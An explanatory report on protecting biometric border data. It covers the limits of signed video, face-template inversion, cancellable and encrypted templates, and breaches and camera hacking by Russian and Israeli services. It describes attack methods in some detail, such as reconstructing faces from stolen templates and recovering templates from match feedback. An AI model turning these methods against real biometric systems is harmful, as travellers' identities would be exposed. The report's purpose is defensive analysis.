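Trimming is harder to notice because ONVIF lets users export part of a recording and still verify it. A clip that starts just after a guard threw the first punch can therefore pass every check. The signed times show which period the clip covers but not what happened outside it. The last seconds of a clip may also lack a signature if the export stopped before the next signed record. ONVIF recommends splitting groups longer than five seconds, which keeps this unsigned end short.

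Anyone can remove all the signatures from a video, and the player will then report it as unsigned rather than altered. Unsigned video is suspicious only if the operator can show that the camera was signing at the time. The signatures also don't cover sound, or some decoding settings that can affect how the picture looks.

Signing under ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on* can show only that video is unaltered since the device signed it, although the document says it proves the video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor. The device signs compressed video, so someone who tampers with the signal before compression gets a valid signature on a false picture. The signing device may even be a separate encoder box connected to an older camera by an ordinary cable.

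A signature shows that a device holding a certain key produced a file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a screen signs what the screen displays. It also does not show that the key is safe. A thief who extracts a camera's key can use it to sign invented footage, and an intruder who controls the camera may be able to do the same without extracting the key. The signed time is only as reliable as the camera's clock.

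### What survives re-encoding

Many websites and messaging services re-encode uploads, meaning they compress the picture or video again. This changes the data even when the result looks identical, so it breaks an ONVIF signature. Copying the file, or moving the compressed video into another type of file, leaves the signature valid if the signing data goes with it. Investigators should therefore keep the original export and use converted copies only for viewing.

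The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) allows for editing with its Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from and what has happened to it. Editing software that supports them can re-encode a video and attach a new signed record that refers to the old one. The viewer then has to trust the software's account of the change as well as the camera. Software that doesn't support Content Credentials may drop the record. ONVIF and C2PA began working together in June 2025, according to Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025).

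Researchers are also trying to hide a mark in the identity photograph itself, so that the proof stays with the picture when someone copies it out of its signed file. *Deep Data Hiding for ICAO-Compliant Face Images* (Rodriguez Chivata, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods. Passport photographs need a semi-fragile mark, which survives ordinary compression but breaks when someone alters the face. A fragile mark would break after almost any change, while a robust one would survive nearly all changes, including a morph.

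| Proof | After an exact copy | After re-encoding | After someone alters the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport-chip signature | Valid | Fails | Fails |
| ONVIF video signature | Valid | Fails | Fails |
| C2PA record | Valid | Fails, unless the software adds a new record | Fails, unless the software adds a new record |
| Semi-fragile hidden mark | Readable | Should stay readable | Should break |

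The survey's compression results are encouraging. RIS, its highest-graded method, recovered the hidden message perfectly from an untouched picture and got 0.31% of the bits wrong after light JPEG compression. But the survey lists a different format, JPEG2000, for storing the photograph on the chip. Its comparison also gives no rates for how often the marks break after morphing, which a passport office would need. Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues add that researchers still need to study how the marks affect face matching.

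Even a perfect mark would not expose a morph made from two unmarked photographs. It would help only if every genuine photograph carried one, so that a missing mark raised suspicion. That again requires a trusted camera to take the original picture.

### Signed video as evidence

Courts need a reason to believe that footage is what the person presenting it says it is. In US federal courts, a witness can vouch for the footage, and a qualified person can certify that a digital copy matches the original, typically by comparing hashes. Investigators also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence and when. A camera signature strengthens that record because anyone can check the file without relying on each person who handled it. Testimony is still needed to establish where the camera stood and whether its clock was right.

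ONVIF lists national security among the fields that need trustworthy footage, both for real-time decisions and for later reviews. A reviewer has time to check a whole recording, but a guard watching live video sees each group of frames before its signature arrives. If a false picture could trigger an armed response, the site also needs to authenticate the camera's connection and have a second way to confirm what is happening.

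The industry now also cites AI-generated video as a reason to sign footage. ONVIF, whose members sell the equipment, warns that doubts about manipulation may lead courts to exclude video that nobody can authenticate, and says that some insurance policies now address the reliability of digital evidence. It does not say how many cases have been disputed. Two of its three examples of manipulation, changing a timestamp and deleting frames, do not require AI. Generative tools have made the third, replacing one person's face with another's, much easier.

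Those tools also make it easier to dismiss genuine footage as fake, and a valid signature is strong evidence against such a claim. But few recordings will have one for some time. ONVIF's rules for certifying products were still a release candidate in 2026, with the final version due at the end of the year. Some manufacturers already have their own systems. Axis' *Signed video* describes the company's system, which ties signatures to each camera's unique identity. A court that required signatures now would have to exclude a lot of genuine video.

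## How can stored face data be made useless to a thief?

People cannot change their faces after a theft as they would a password, so the operator has to store face data in a form that it can replace and that a thief cannot turn back into pictures or match against other databases. Most methods rely on a secret key, so they work only while the thief does not have the key. They also do not protect ordinary photographs stored beside the records.

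### From a template back to a face

Template inversion turns a template, typically a list of 512 numbers, back into a picture of the face. The attacker runs thousands of public photographs through the recognition program, collects the resulting templates, and trains an image generator to recreate each face from its template. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the program. Given a stolen template, the generator produces an image of the face it came from.

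Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, trained such a generator on 70,000 photographs. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, tested the harder case, where the thief doesn't know which program made the templates. They trained their generator on five recognition programs and tested it against seven others. The table gives the share of rebuilt faces that matched when the false match rate was 0.1%. Its last row covers the six unknown programs on which the researchers could also test earlier methods.

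| Stolen templates | Match the original photograph | Match another photograph of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Known program, everyday photographs | 99.9% | 95% |
| Known program, photographs taken at different ages | 99% | 33% |
| Unknown program, everyday photographs | 25–37% | 15–17% |

The last column matters more to an impostor, who has to match whatever picture the next system has stored. Earlier methods did no better than chance against an unknown program. Keeping the program secret therefore still reduces the damage, but at a 15% success rate a thief with a million templates would get about 150,000 usable faces.

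Faces rebuilt from one program's templates also fooled other programs. In the April tests, six programs that the generator had not trained against matched between 60% and 94% of the rebuilt faces to a different photograph of the same person. People also recognised the faces, with 156 volunteers picking the right person from four photographs 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the three wrong photographs were chosen at random, so a difference in age or sex would often have been enough to identify the right one.

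### What ISO/IEC 24745 asks for

ISO/IEC 24745 is the international standard for protecting biometric information. The British data-protection regulator explains its requirements for templates in ICO's *How do we keep biometric data secure?*:

- **Irreversibility:** it is hard to learn what a person looks like from the stored record.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can use the records to find the same person in two databases.
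- **Renewability:** the operator can cancel a record and issue a different one for the same face.

Unprotected face templates, the numbers a recognition program computes from a photograph, are useful to a thief. A generative model can reconstruct a face from a template. If two agencies use the same program, their templates of the same person match directly, so a thief can link the records. Taking a new photograph doesn't replace a stolen template, because it gives nearly the same numbers.

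The ICO points out that renewing templates relies on keeping the original pictures, since otherwise everyone may have to enrol again. But those pictures are more useful to a thief than the templates, so the operator has to encrypt them separately and store them where the matching system can't access them.

### Why disk encryption is not enough

Disk encryption protects face data if someone steals a drive or buys a discarded one, but not while the data is in use. Ordinary encryption turns two nearly identical templates into unrelated strings, so the server has to decrypt the gallery before searching it, and a busy border system may keep the readable copy in memory all day. An intruder on the running server can read the same data as the matching program.

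Websites avoid this problem for passwords by storing only a hash, the short string described in the previous section, and comparing hashes at login. This fails for faces because two photographs of one person never give exactly the same template, and even the smallest difference changes the whole hash.

### Rotating the template

A cancellable template is one the operator has transformed with a secret, so that the matcher can compare transformed templates without restoring the originals. The simplest transformation is a rotation.

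Suppose that templates have only two numbers. The enrolled face is x = (0.6, 0.8) and the live face is y = (0.8, 0.6). The matcher multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results, which gives the inner product:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

A secret 90-degree rotation changes any pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The enrolled face changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), and the live face changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is still 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Rotation preserves the angles between templates, so the matcher is exactly as accurate as before, and the database holds only (−0.8, 0.6).

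If a thief copies that record, the operator can switch to a 180-degree turn. The new record is (−0.6, −0.8), which the operator can compute from the old one without a new photograph or a visit from the traveller. A live picture then becomes (−0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.96 against the new record and 0.28 against the stolen one. With 512 numbers and a random rotation, the stolen record would usually score close to 0.

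This protection is lost if the rotation leaks too. The thief turns (−0.8, 0.6) back by 90 degrees, recovers (0.6, 0.8) and can rebuild the face. Changing the rotation protects the new record, but the thief still has the rebuilt face. A thief may also work out the rotation from people whose original templates are known. One such person is enough in the two-number example, and about 512 would be enough for a real template if the system used the same rotation for everyone.

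*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, published in 2025, proposes treating the recognition model itself as the secret and replacing it if templates are stolen. Templates from the old model don't match those from the new one, so a thief can't use them to pass a check by the new model. However, a thief who can invert the old model's templates can still reconstruct a face.

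### Transformations that are harder to undo

PolyProtect is a cancellable scheme that also discards information. It combines five numbers at a time into one, using secret multipliers and powers. In a smaller example with two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, the secret might be to square the first and multiply it by 3, then subtract twice the second:

3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.8 = −0.52

Many other pairs give the same answer, including 0 and 0.26, so even someone who knows the secret cannot work out the pair from one stored number. But a record holds many such numbers, and a computer can search for a template that fits them all.

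*A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) found that a better search method recovered face templates from PolyProtect records more easily than the scheme's first evaluation had suggested. The paper proposes picking a random secret, attacking the resulting record, and trying another secret if the attack succeeds. The attack counts as successful even if the recovered template would pass only at a very loose threshold, with a false match rate of 20%. This makes the known attack much harder, but it doesn't prove that the templates can't be recovered, and PolyProtect had passed its earlier tests as well.

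Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel were designing a system for distributing humanitarian aid, where a person might enrol twice to collect two rations. If each enrolment has its own secret, the operator cannot detect this, because two records of the same face look unrelated. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026), they therefore tested one secret for the whole system and found three ways of choosing it that kept the records irreversible. Sharing a secret may reduce accuracy, though: *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) reports that error rates were almost always higher than for unprotected records when everyone's records shared the same secret.

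A border authority needs to link its own records to find one person with two identities, so it can make those records unlinkable only to outsiders.

### Locking a secret with a face

A biometric cryptosystem uses the face to lock a random secret, which a similar enough face can unlock. It stores neither the face template nor a transformed copy that a matcher can score. One common type, fuzzy commitment, uses error correction to tolerate differences between two pictures of the same face.

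In a simplified example, the secret is 10, and the system writes each digit three times to get 111000. The enrolled face, converted to binary digits, is 101100. The system compares the two strings and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 010100. It stores that string and a hash of the secret, then deletes everything else. Later it combines a live face with the stored string in the same way and takes the majority digit in each group of three.

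| Live face | Digits | Combined with 010100 | Secret recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, one digit different | 101110 | 111010 | 10, so the hash matches |
| Stranger | 010101 | 000001 | 00, so the hash does not match |

A real secret has to be much longer, since anyone could try all four possibilities here. This method has the advantage that the operator has no key to protect. But a thief can test a stolen record against a large collection of faces, with no guard watching and no limit on attempts. At a false match rate of 0.1%, about one face in a thousand would open it.

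Faces also vary more between pictures than in the toy example, which makes error correction difficult. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues ruled out cryptosystems for the aid project because of accuracy problems and because they expected one to be difficult to build.

### Comparing faces without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. Applied to the two-number example, a search runs as follows:

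1. At enrolment, the system encrypts 0.6 and 0.8 with a public key and stores the results.
2. When the live template (0.8, 0.6) arrives, the database server multiplies the encrypted 0.6 by 0.8 and the encrypted 0.8 by 0.6, then adds the two. It now holds an encrypted 0.96, which it cannot read.
3. A separate key server decrypts the score, compares it with the threshold, and returns either the record number or a rejection.

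If the face templates are encrypted, a thief who copies the database gets what looks like random data. Encrypting the same template twice gives different results, so the thief cannot link the records either. However, a thief who also gets the key can read everything.

*IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) makes matching against encrypted stored templates fast by reducing each number in a template to −1, 0 or 1, so that the server only has to add. The database server can still read the live template. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues, 2026) encrypts the live template as well, which an agency might want if another company ran its servers.

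| Method | Faces in gallery | Time per search | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 million | 0.06 s | 2 GB |
| Encrypted gallery (Kim and colleagues) | 1 million | 0.13–0.75 s | 4.1–6.6 GB |
| Fuzzy commitment, estimated by Kim and colleagues | 1 million | 98 s | 1,024 GB |
| Encrypted gallery and live template (De Micheli and colleagues), ordinary processor | 1.05 million | 115 s | 195 GB |
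| The same, with eight graphics processors | 524,288 | 0.22 s | Not given |

The first three rows show results from one desktop processor, so protecting only the gallery now takes little computing power. Search time grows in proportion to the size of the gallery. At the fastest setting, searching 100 million faces would take that desktop about 13 seconds and require 410 GB, and an agency could divide the work among several machines.

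Encrypting the live template as well is practical for small galleries. De Micheli and colleagues searched 1,024 faces, more than enough for one flight, in about a quarter of a second on a single graphics processor. That time excludes network delay and the encryption of the live template. A 1:1 check is easier still, and *CipherFace* (2025) reports about 38 milliseconds to encrypt, compare and decrypt.

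Protecting stored face templates reduces accuracy only slightly. In tests by De Micheli and colleagues, encryption changed one decision in 2.2 million comparisons. The simplified templates in *IDFace* reduced accuracy slightly more. In one search test, the share of people found fell from 96.4% to 95.2% at the fastest setting.

### What repeated answers give away

Encryption hides the stored face templates but not the system's responses. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) showed in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* that an attacker who can submit invented templates under someone's name can reconstruct that person's template from the responses, no matter how the operator has protected it.

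If the system returns similarity scores, an attacker can recover a template of 512 numbers from 512 scores. If it returns only yes or no, the attacker has to find many points on the boundary between acceptance and rejection and calculate the template at the centre. By one formula, this takes roughly 11,000 attempts at a false match rate of 0.1%, with 20 attempts for each boundary point. Knowledge of what real faces look like cut the number of attempts by more than 80%.

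A traveller standing at a gate cannot carry out this attack, because it requires control of the sensor or its connection. The camera authentication described in the previous section is therefore the first defence. The system should also return decisions without scores and limit failed attempts. At ten attempts a day, 11,000 attempts would take three years, and even a fifth of that number would take seven months.

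### Where to keep the faces

Every design so far assumes that the operator holds a gallery. Many checks do not need one.

| Storage | What one theft exposes | What it allows | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport, phone or smart card | One person | Verification (1:1) | Find someone enrolled under two names |
| Door reader or handheld scanner | The people on that device | Search of a small group, even without a network | Find people enrolled only elsewhere |
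| Temporary gallery for one flight | A few hundred people, for a few hours | Search among expected travellers | Recognise anyone who is not expected |
| Central database | Everyone | Duplicate searches and checks against past visits | Limit the damage from one break-in |

Storing face data on each person's own device does the most to limit the damage from a theft, which is why the European Data Protection Board preferred it for airport convenience schemes. However, operators lose some control, and the ICO warns that they may find security threats harder to spot because they have no access to the recognition system.

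A smart card can do the comparison itself, so the face data never leaves it. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) describes a card that stores a template of 64 or 128 binary digits and returns only whether the face matches. The short template reduces accuracy. In a test on 55 people, at a false match rate of 0.1%, the system accepted 71% of genuine comparisons with 64 digits and 66% with 128. A gate that turned away three in ten staff would be unusable, so a card for this purpose needs a longer template.

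A watchlist search needs stored face data only for the people on the list. The system can compare each passer-by with that data and delete the picture at once if there is no match, a practice the ICO gives as an example of limiting storage. Finding one person with two identities, however, requires a record of everyone who has enrolled. A border authority could therefore compare most travellers 1:1 with their passports, keep a small watchlist near the gate, and run duplicate searches only at enrolment, on a separate system that the gates cannot reach.

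### Keys, logs, names and deletion

Encrypting the gallery protects very little if the key is stored on the same server. Operators can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it, and require two people to approve any change. An intruder may still be able to send requests to the module, so it should answer only the kinds of request that matching needs and limit their number. A backup should not contain both the gallery and the key, because anyone who stole it could decrypt the gallery.

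Access logs cannot stop a theft, but they can help the operator notice it sooner and cancel the stolen templates, which stay useful to a thief until then. The logs should go to a machine that the gallery's administrators cannot alter. If an officer who normally opens 50 records a day opens 5,000, the system should raise an alarm that day rather than wait for the next audit.

The operator can also store names separately from faces. The gallery then holds only templates and random record numbers, while a second database, with different keys and administrators, links the numbers to people. A thief needs both databases to match the templates to names. The templates are still not anonymous, because the thief could rebuild a face from one and search for it online or in another stolen database. The ICO accepts that biometric data may be impossible to anonymise completely.

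An operator can encrypt each flight's gallery with its own key and destroy that key after departure, which makes the gallery and any backups unreadable. This gives better evidence than a promise of deletion, since nobody can prove that no copy of a file survives. The security module can sign a record of the key's destruction. An auditor can also enrol a test traveller and check, after the key is destroyed, that neither the live system nor a restored backup can find that traveller. None of this helps if someone copied the decrypted gallery before the key was destroyed.

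### What the large border systems are known to use

CBP already uses per-flight galleries, encrypted connections, and audited deletion by airlines and airports. These measures limit what a thief can take from a boarding gate or an airline, but they do much less to protect the central store of foreign travellers' photographs.

The EU's Entry/Exit System also depends on a central database, which the law protects with encryption in transit, individual user accounts and search logs.

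Neither the American regulation nor the European one requires cancellable templates or homomorphic comparison, so a traveller's record may not have either protection, even though both exist in the laboratory. Both systems also keep photographs. A thief who obtained these in readable form would not need to reconstruct a face from a template, so the photographs would have to be encrypted before template protection could help, under a key that the matching service does not hold.

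## How have border agencies' records been exposed?

The best-documented case is a 2019 break-in to a US contractor's network. The network held about 100,000 pictures of travellers, which the contractor had copied from a border crossing without permission. Auditors have since found weak protection in a European police and border database and at American airport checkpoints, though nobody has reported a theft from either. The problems in these cases came from contractors, staff accounts and slow repairs, and none involved a mask, a morph or a false video signal.

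### Three maintenance visits in Texas

In 2018 CBP began a trial called the Vehicle Face System at the Anzalduas crossing in Texas. CBP wanted to photograph people in cars moving at under 20 miles an hour and match them against a gallery of recent travellers. It used the pictures only to test the technology, not to check identities or record crossings. CBP hired the technology company Unisys to build the system, and Unisys subcontracted the supply of cameras to Perceptics.

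The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) described what went wrong in *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020). A computer connected to the cameras held pictures of drivers and passengers. On 31 August 2018, 2 November 2018 and 31 January 2019, Perceptics asked CBP's help desk for access to the equipment to do routine jobs, such as replacing lenses and switching the cameras to black and white. CBP and Unisys approved the jobs.

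Perceptics staff did the work, but they also plugged an unencrypted hard drive into an open USB port and copied the pictures, which none of the approvals allowed. The drive went back to the company's office in Knoxville, Tennessee, where staff loaded the pictures onto a server. Unisys investigated and concluded that Perceptics had wanted to use the pictures to improve performance.

Some time before 13 May 2019, a hacker attacked Perceptics' network with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The hacker demanded 20 bitcoin within 72 hours. Perceptics did not pay, and the hacker posted more than 9,000 files on the dark web, a part of the internet reachable only with special software.

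| What CBP counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Face image files on Perceptics' network | More than 184,000 |
| Face images left after removing duplicates | About 100,000 |
| Face images found on the dark web | 19 |
| Licence-plate images on Perceptics' network | 105,000 |

The figure of 19 covers only the pictures CBP found online. The hacker may have kept or sold others. The inspectors could not confirm the total number of pictures, and they did not question Unisys or Perceptics directly, so their account relies on CBP and the documents it held.

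CBP had allowed Perceptics to collect the licence-plate images under a contract from 2008 to 2010 and in a trial in 2016, but the company kept them longer than the permitted year. The hacker also took emails, system settings and technical drawings from CBP's licence-plate programmes. These could be more useful than the pictures to someone planning another attack.

CBP's privacy staff judged the risk to travellers low. The stolen pictures had no names or other personal details, although anyone with a face-search tool could try to find the names. Template protection would not have helped, because these were ordinary photographs.

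### What would have stopped each step

| What happened | Control that would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|
| A computer at the crossing stored travellers' pictures | Sending them to CBP's own network and deleting the local copy |
| Repair staff opened the equipment with a valid approval | An escort, and a maintenance login that cannot open pictures |
| They plugged in their own drive | Blocked USB ports |
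| They copied pictures that anyone could read | Encrypted storage, with a key that repair staff do not have |
| They took the drive away and loaded the pictures onto a company server | Software that reports bulk copying to CBP |
| A hacker broke into the company's network | Security checks on the contractor's network, or no pictures there to steal |
| CBP heard about the break-in late | A duty on the subcontractor to alert CBP directly |

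Either blocking the ports or encrypting the pictures would have prevented the loss. An alert about copying would have come too late for the August pictures but could have prevented the November and January visits.

The contract required the companies to report an incident within an hour of discovering it. But CBP learned of the break-in from a news article on 24 May 2019, about a week after Perceptics had told Unisys.

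Most of CBP's other safeguards were administrative. Perceptics employees had completed courses on privacy and computer security. CBP's contract with Unisys correctly included its security clauses, as did Unisys's contract with Perceptics. CBP had also produced 56 privacy documents while developing its entry and exit programme. These measures gave CBP grounds to punish the copying afterwards, but only a technical barrier could have prevented it.

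### Was the contractor to blame?

CBP accepted the inspectors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that it had failed to protect the data adequately. According to Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak*, CBP's chief accountability officer, Henry Moak, blamed "a subcontractor who disregarded the terms of their contract". CBP also pointed out that the USB port was inside a locked enclosure and that Perceptics had never asked for access to the data.

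DHS OIG replied with the stronger argument that CBP is responsible for securing its technology even when a subcontractor supplies the equipment. Perceptics did break the rules, but the lock kept out only people who had no reason to open the enclosure. Repair staff were the most likely to reach the USB ports, so CBP needed to guard against them. CBP disabled the ports soon after the breach and could have done so before the trial began.

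### What CBP changed afterwards

CBP took the equipment out of service, cancelled Perceptics employees' access and required Unisys to end its contract with Perceptics. In June 2019 CBP suspended Perceptics from federal contracts. It lifted the suspension in September, after the company agreed to fix the problems CBP's investigation had found.

CBP said it took about four months to update the software on similar equipment to support encryption. It also sent specialists to four airports and a test facility to look for pictures stored on other devices. They examined three of the five sites closely and found none. But CBP identified possible security weaknesses at four airports running similar trials, so Anzalduas was probably not the only site with gaps.

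The specialists' recommendations included encrypting connections that still carried unencrypted data, and examining vendors' hard drives to check the claim that they stored no pictures. CBP also asked all its IT contractors to sign statements that they were complying with their contracts. Examining the drives is the better safeguard, since Perceptics had signed similar promises.

CBP told the inspectors that it had finished this work by January 2020. The inspectors still kept all three of their recommendations open in September 2020, partly because CBP's plan for checking outside companies' equipment did not appear to cover the entry and exit programme specifically.

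### The leaked audit of the Schengen Information System

Border guards and police across Europe use the Schengen Information System to look up wanted or missing people and stolen objects. It holds about 93 million records, according to heise online's *EU border system SIS II with numerous security gaps*. Most concern objects such as cars and identity documents, but about 1.7 million concern people, some 195,000 of whom the authorities class as possible threats to national security. The records can include photographs and fingerprints. A leak could expose people who do not know they are in the database and warn those trying to avoid arrest.

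The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, visited eu-LISA's technical site in Strasbourg in December 2023 and adopted its findings in September 2024. The public summary, EDPS's *Audit Report on Large-Scale IT System Concerned* (2025), lists the subjects the auditors examined, including access control and network security, but does not describe any flaws. In it, the EDPS praises eu-LISA's cooperation and tells the agency to report every three months on its progress with the recommendations.

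The flaws became public in July 2025, when Bloomberg and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports published an article based on the confidential report and internal emails. The auditors had rated thousands of weaknesses as "high" severity. They had also found that too many accounts had administrator rights to the database. Statewatch's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025) quotes them calling this "an avoidable weakness that could be exploited by internal attackers". Sixty-nine people who did not work directly for the EU had access without the necessary security clearance.

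The journalists found no evidence that anyone had stolen data or gained unauthorised access. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because an administrator who misuses an account may also be able to hide the traces. The reported "thousands" of flaws may overstate the number of separate weaknesses, because security scans can count one outdated component again for each machine it runs on.

### Five and a half years for a repair

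According to heise online, the French contractor Sopra Steria took between eight months and five and a half years to fix problems that eu-LISA had reported. Its contract allowed two months for critical and high-severity flaws, counted from the release of a patch, so some of the delays may not have broken the contract. Attackers could still have used the flaws in the meantime.

Part of the dispute was about money. After eu-LISA reported several flaws in 2022, Sopra Steria asked for an extra €19,000 to fix them. The agency replied that the €519,000 to €619,000 it paid each month for maintenance already covered the work.

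Sopra Steria did not answer the detailed allegations. Engadget's *The EU's border security software is reportedly full of holes* reports that the company said it had followed the strict legal and contractual rules that govern the system. eu-LISA said that all its systems "undergo continuous risk assessments, regular vulnerability scans, and security testing". Neither reply explains the delays. Regular scans find flaws but do not repair them, and the emails show that eu-LISA already knew about some of the flaws.

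The auditors also criticised eu-LISA for failing to tell its management board about the security gaps, according to Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities*. This made it harder for the board to put pressure on the contractor or pay for more staff.

In eu-LISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the board has since stressed the need to carry out the EDPS's recommendations on time and encouraged the agency to depend less on contractors. The agency reports that it has implemented 98% of audit recommendations overall, but this figure does not show how many of the remaining 2% concern the Schengen database. A second layer of encryption protects the system's data in transit, but not from someone who logs in as an administrator.

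The Schengen database runs on a network separate from the public internet, which makes its flaws harder for outsiders to reach. That separation may weaken when eu-LISA links the database to the Entry/Exit System, the newer register of visitors, which has an internet connection. The agency's plans for 2027 and 2028 include fitting both systems into a shared architecture, so it has limited time to fix the old flaws first.

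### Face data at American airports

In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General published a summary of its audit of the face-recognition equipment that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses at airport checkpoints to compare passengers with their identity documents. The auditors found a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' privacy, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), an article from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that is critical of the programme. The detailed findings are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weakness is or check whether the TSA has fixed it.

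*DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) describes what is probably the same audit. A vendor of the checkpoint equipment could view and extract images of passengers' passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge. The finding is not evidence that the vendor took any images. It still closely resembles the problem at Anzalduas seven years earlier, when CBP also had no means of noticing that a supplier was copying pictures.

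An identity document is more useful to a thief than a roadside photograph because it links a face to a name and a document number.

### Accounts with too much power

The Schengen auditors' complaint about administrator accounts also applies to the agencies that hold American travellers' data. DHS OIG audited CBP's access controls between October 2024 and December 2025. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* that everyone with access to CBP's network, more than 76,000 people, could use one highly privileged account. With it, any of them could have changed passwords, altered permissions or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data.

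*DHS OIG Finds CBP IT Access Control Deficiencies* (Jamison, 2026) reports that that data included biometric records. The auditors also found more than 100 ways for ordinary users to gain administrator rights. CBP had failed to promptly close 20% of the sampled accounts of departed employees and 15% of those of departed contractors. Among staff who had changed jobs within CBP, 17% kept access they no longer needed.

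Database encryption gives little protection here, because an intruder who had stolen one ordinary employee's password could have used the privileged account to take over another account with permission to read the records.

CBP attributed the failures partly to human error and difficulty tracking changes to accounts. It revoked the excessive privileges the auditors had identified, and a later scan found no similar mistakes. In September it still had to show the auditors that it had analysed the roughly 100 routes to administrator rights.

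A separate audit found the same kind of problem at the TSA. *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the agency had not secured its privileged accounts, reviewed access every year or consistently closed the accounts of people who left. The auditors blamed staff shortages, limited resources and inadequate policies. The TSA now reviews access monthly. The audit was the fifth of access controls at a DHS agency, which suggests a weakness across the department.

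### Contractors, trials and late repairs

Outside companies were involved in all three of the main cases. Perceptics copied pictures, uncleared outside workers had access to the Schengen database, and a checkpoint vendor could extract identity documents. Border agencies cannot avoid contractors, since few can build or repair this equipment themselves, but they can limit what contractors can access. A technician who changes a lens, for example, does not need to see the pictures. Keeping readable pictures off the equipment also protects the pictures if someone steals a device or an enemy captures one from armed forces.

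Trials need the same controls as working systems. The pictures taken at Anzalduas played no part in border decisions, but they showed real travellers and were as sensitive as any others. After the breach, CBP's specialists proposed policies including a security check before any new application goes into use. The evidence that trials are especially risky comes mainly from this one programme, but any agency may treat a trial as temporary even though stolen pictures last for years.

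Late repairs are partly a contract problem. The Schengen contract set a deadline, but the two sides still argued over who should pay for repairs. A border authority can reduce such disputes by stating in the contract that the regular fee covers security repairs, setting a penalty for each week of delay, and sending the list of overdue flaws to its own board.

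## How have armed forces and spies taken over cameras, and what stops them?

State hackers often get into cameras by trying factory passwords or exploiting old flaws the owner never patched. Changing the passwords and installing updates blocks both routes. These steps do less against an intelligence service that spends years on one city's camera network, as Israel reportedly did in Tehran. Even if a guarded site secures all its own cameras, hackers may still be able to watch it through a neighbour's.

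These intruders usually want the live view more than the stored records, because it shows who arrives, when, and in what vehicle. Most of the cameras in the cases below were ordinary traffic, shop or home cameras. A face-recognition camera is also a networked computer and can have the same weaknesses, but it gives an intruder more information.

### Russia's search for aid shipments

By March 2022, within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had begun a large campaign against internet-connected cameras. According to NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint advisory by 21 agencies from 11 countries, the unit's servers tried to log in to cameras with the default passwords that manufacturers publish, and probably guessed at others. Successful attempts returned a still picture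 and technical details such as the resolution.

In the agencies' sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, Ukraine accounted for 81.0% of the attempts, Romania for 9.9%, Poland for 4.0%, and Hungary and Slovakia together for 4.5%. The agencies do not say how many attempts succeeded. The other four countries all border Ukraine, which fits the agencies' judgement that the unit probably used private cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations, along with municipal traffic cameras, to follow supplies into Ukraine. The same unit broke into logistics companies and looked for documents listing train numbers, container numbers, routes and cargo. A camera beside the track could then have shown that a listed train had arrived. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, suggests in its *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory on Malicious Cyber Activities of the Russian GRU* (2025)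 that the tracking may have been meant to prepare sabotage or military attacks.

The Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, reported in *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (2026) that at least one Russian service was still hacking cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine. It ran image-recognition software on the footage to find military vehicles and their loads. In Ukraine, the Russians used what they found in attempts to kill soldiers and destroy equipment. The Dutch services had not seen them use this information for attacks anywhere else.

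According to The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks*, only a few cameras in the Netherlands were confirmed hacked, and Moscow has repeatedly denied hacking Western countries. Even a few may be enough to monitor military transport if they overlook a road it uses.

### Tehran's traffic cameras

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. The Financial Times reported in *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (The Irish Times, 2026) that Israel had had access to nearly all the city's traffic cameras for years. Hackers encrypted the pictures and sent them to servers in Israel.

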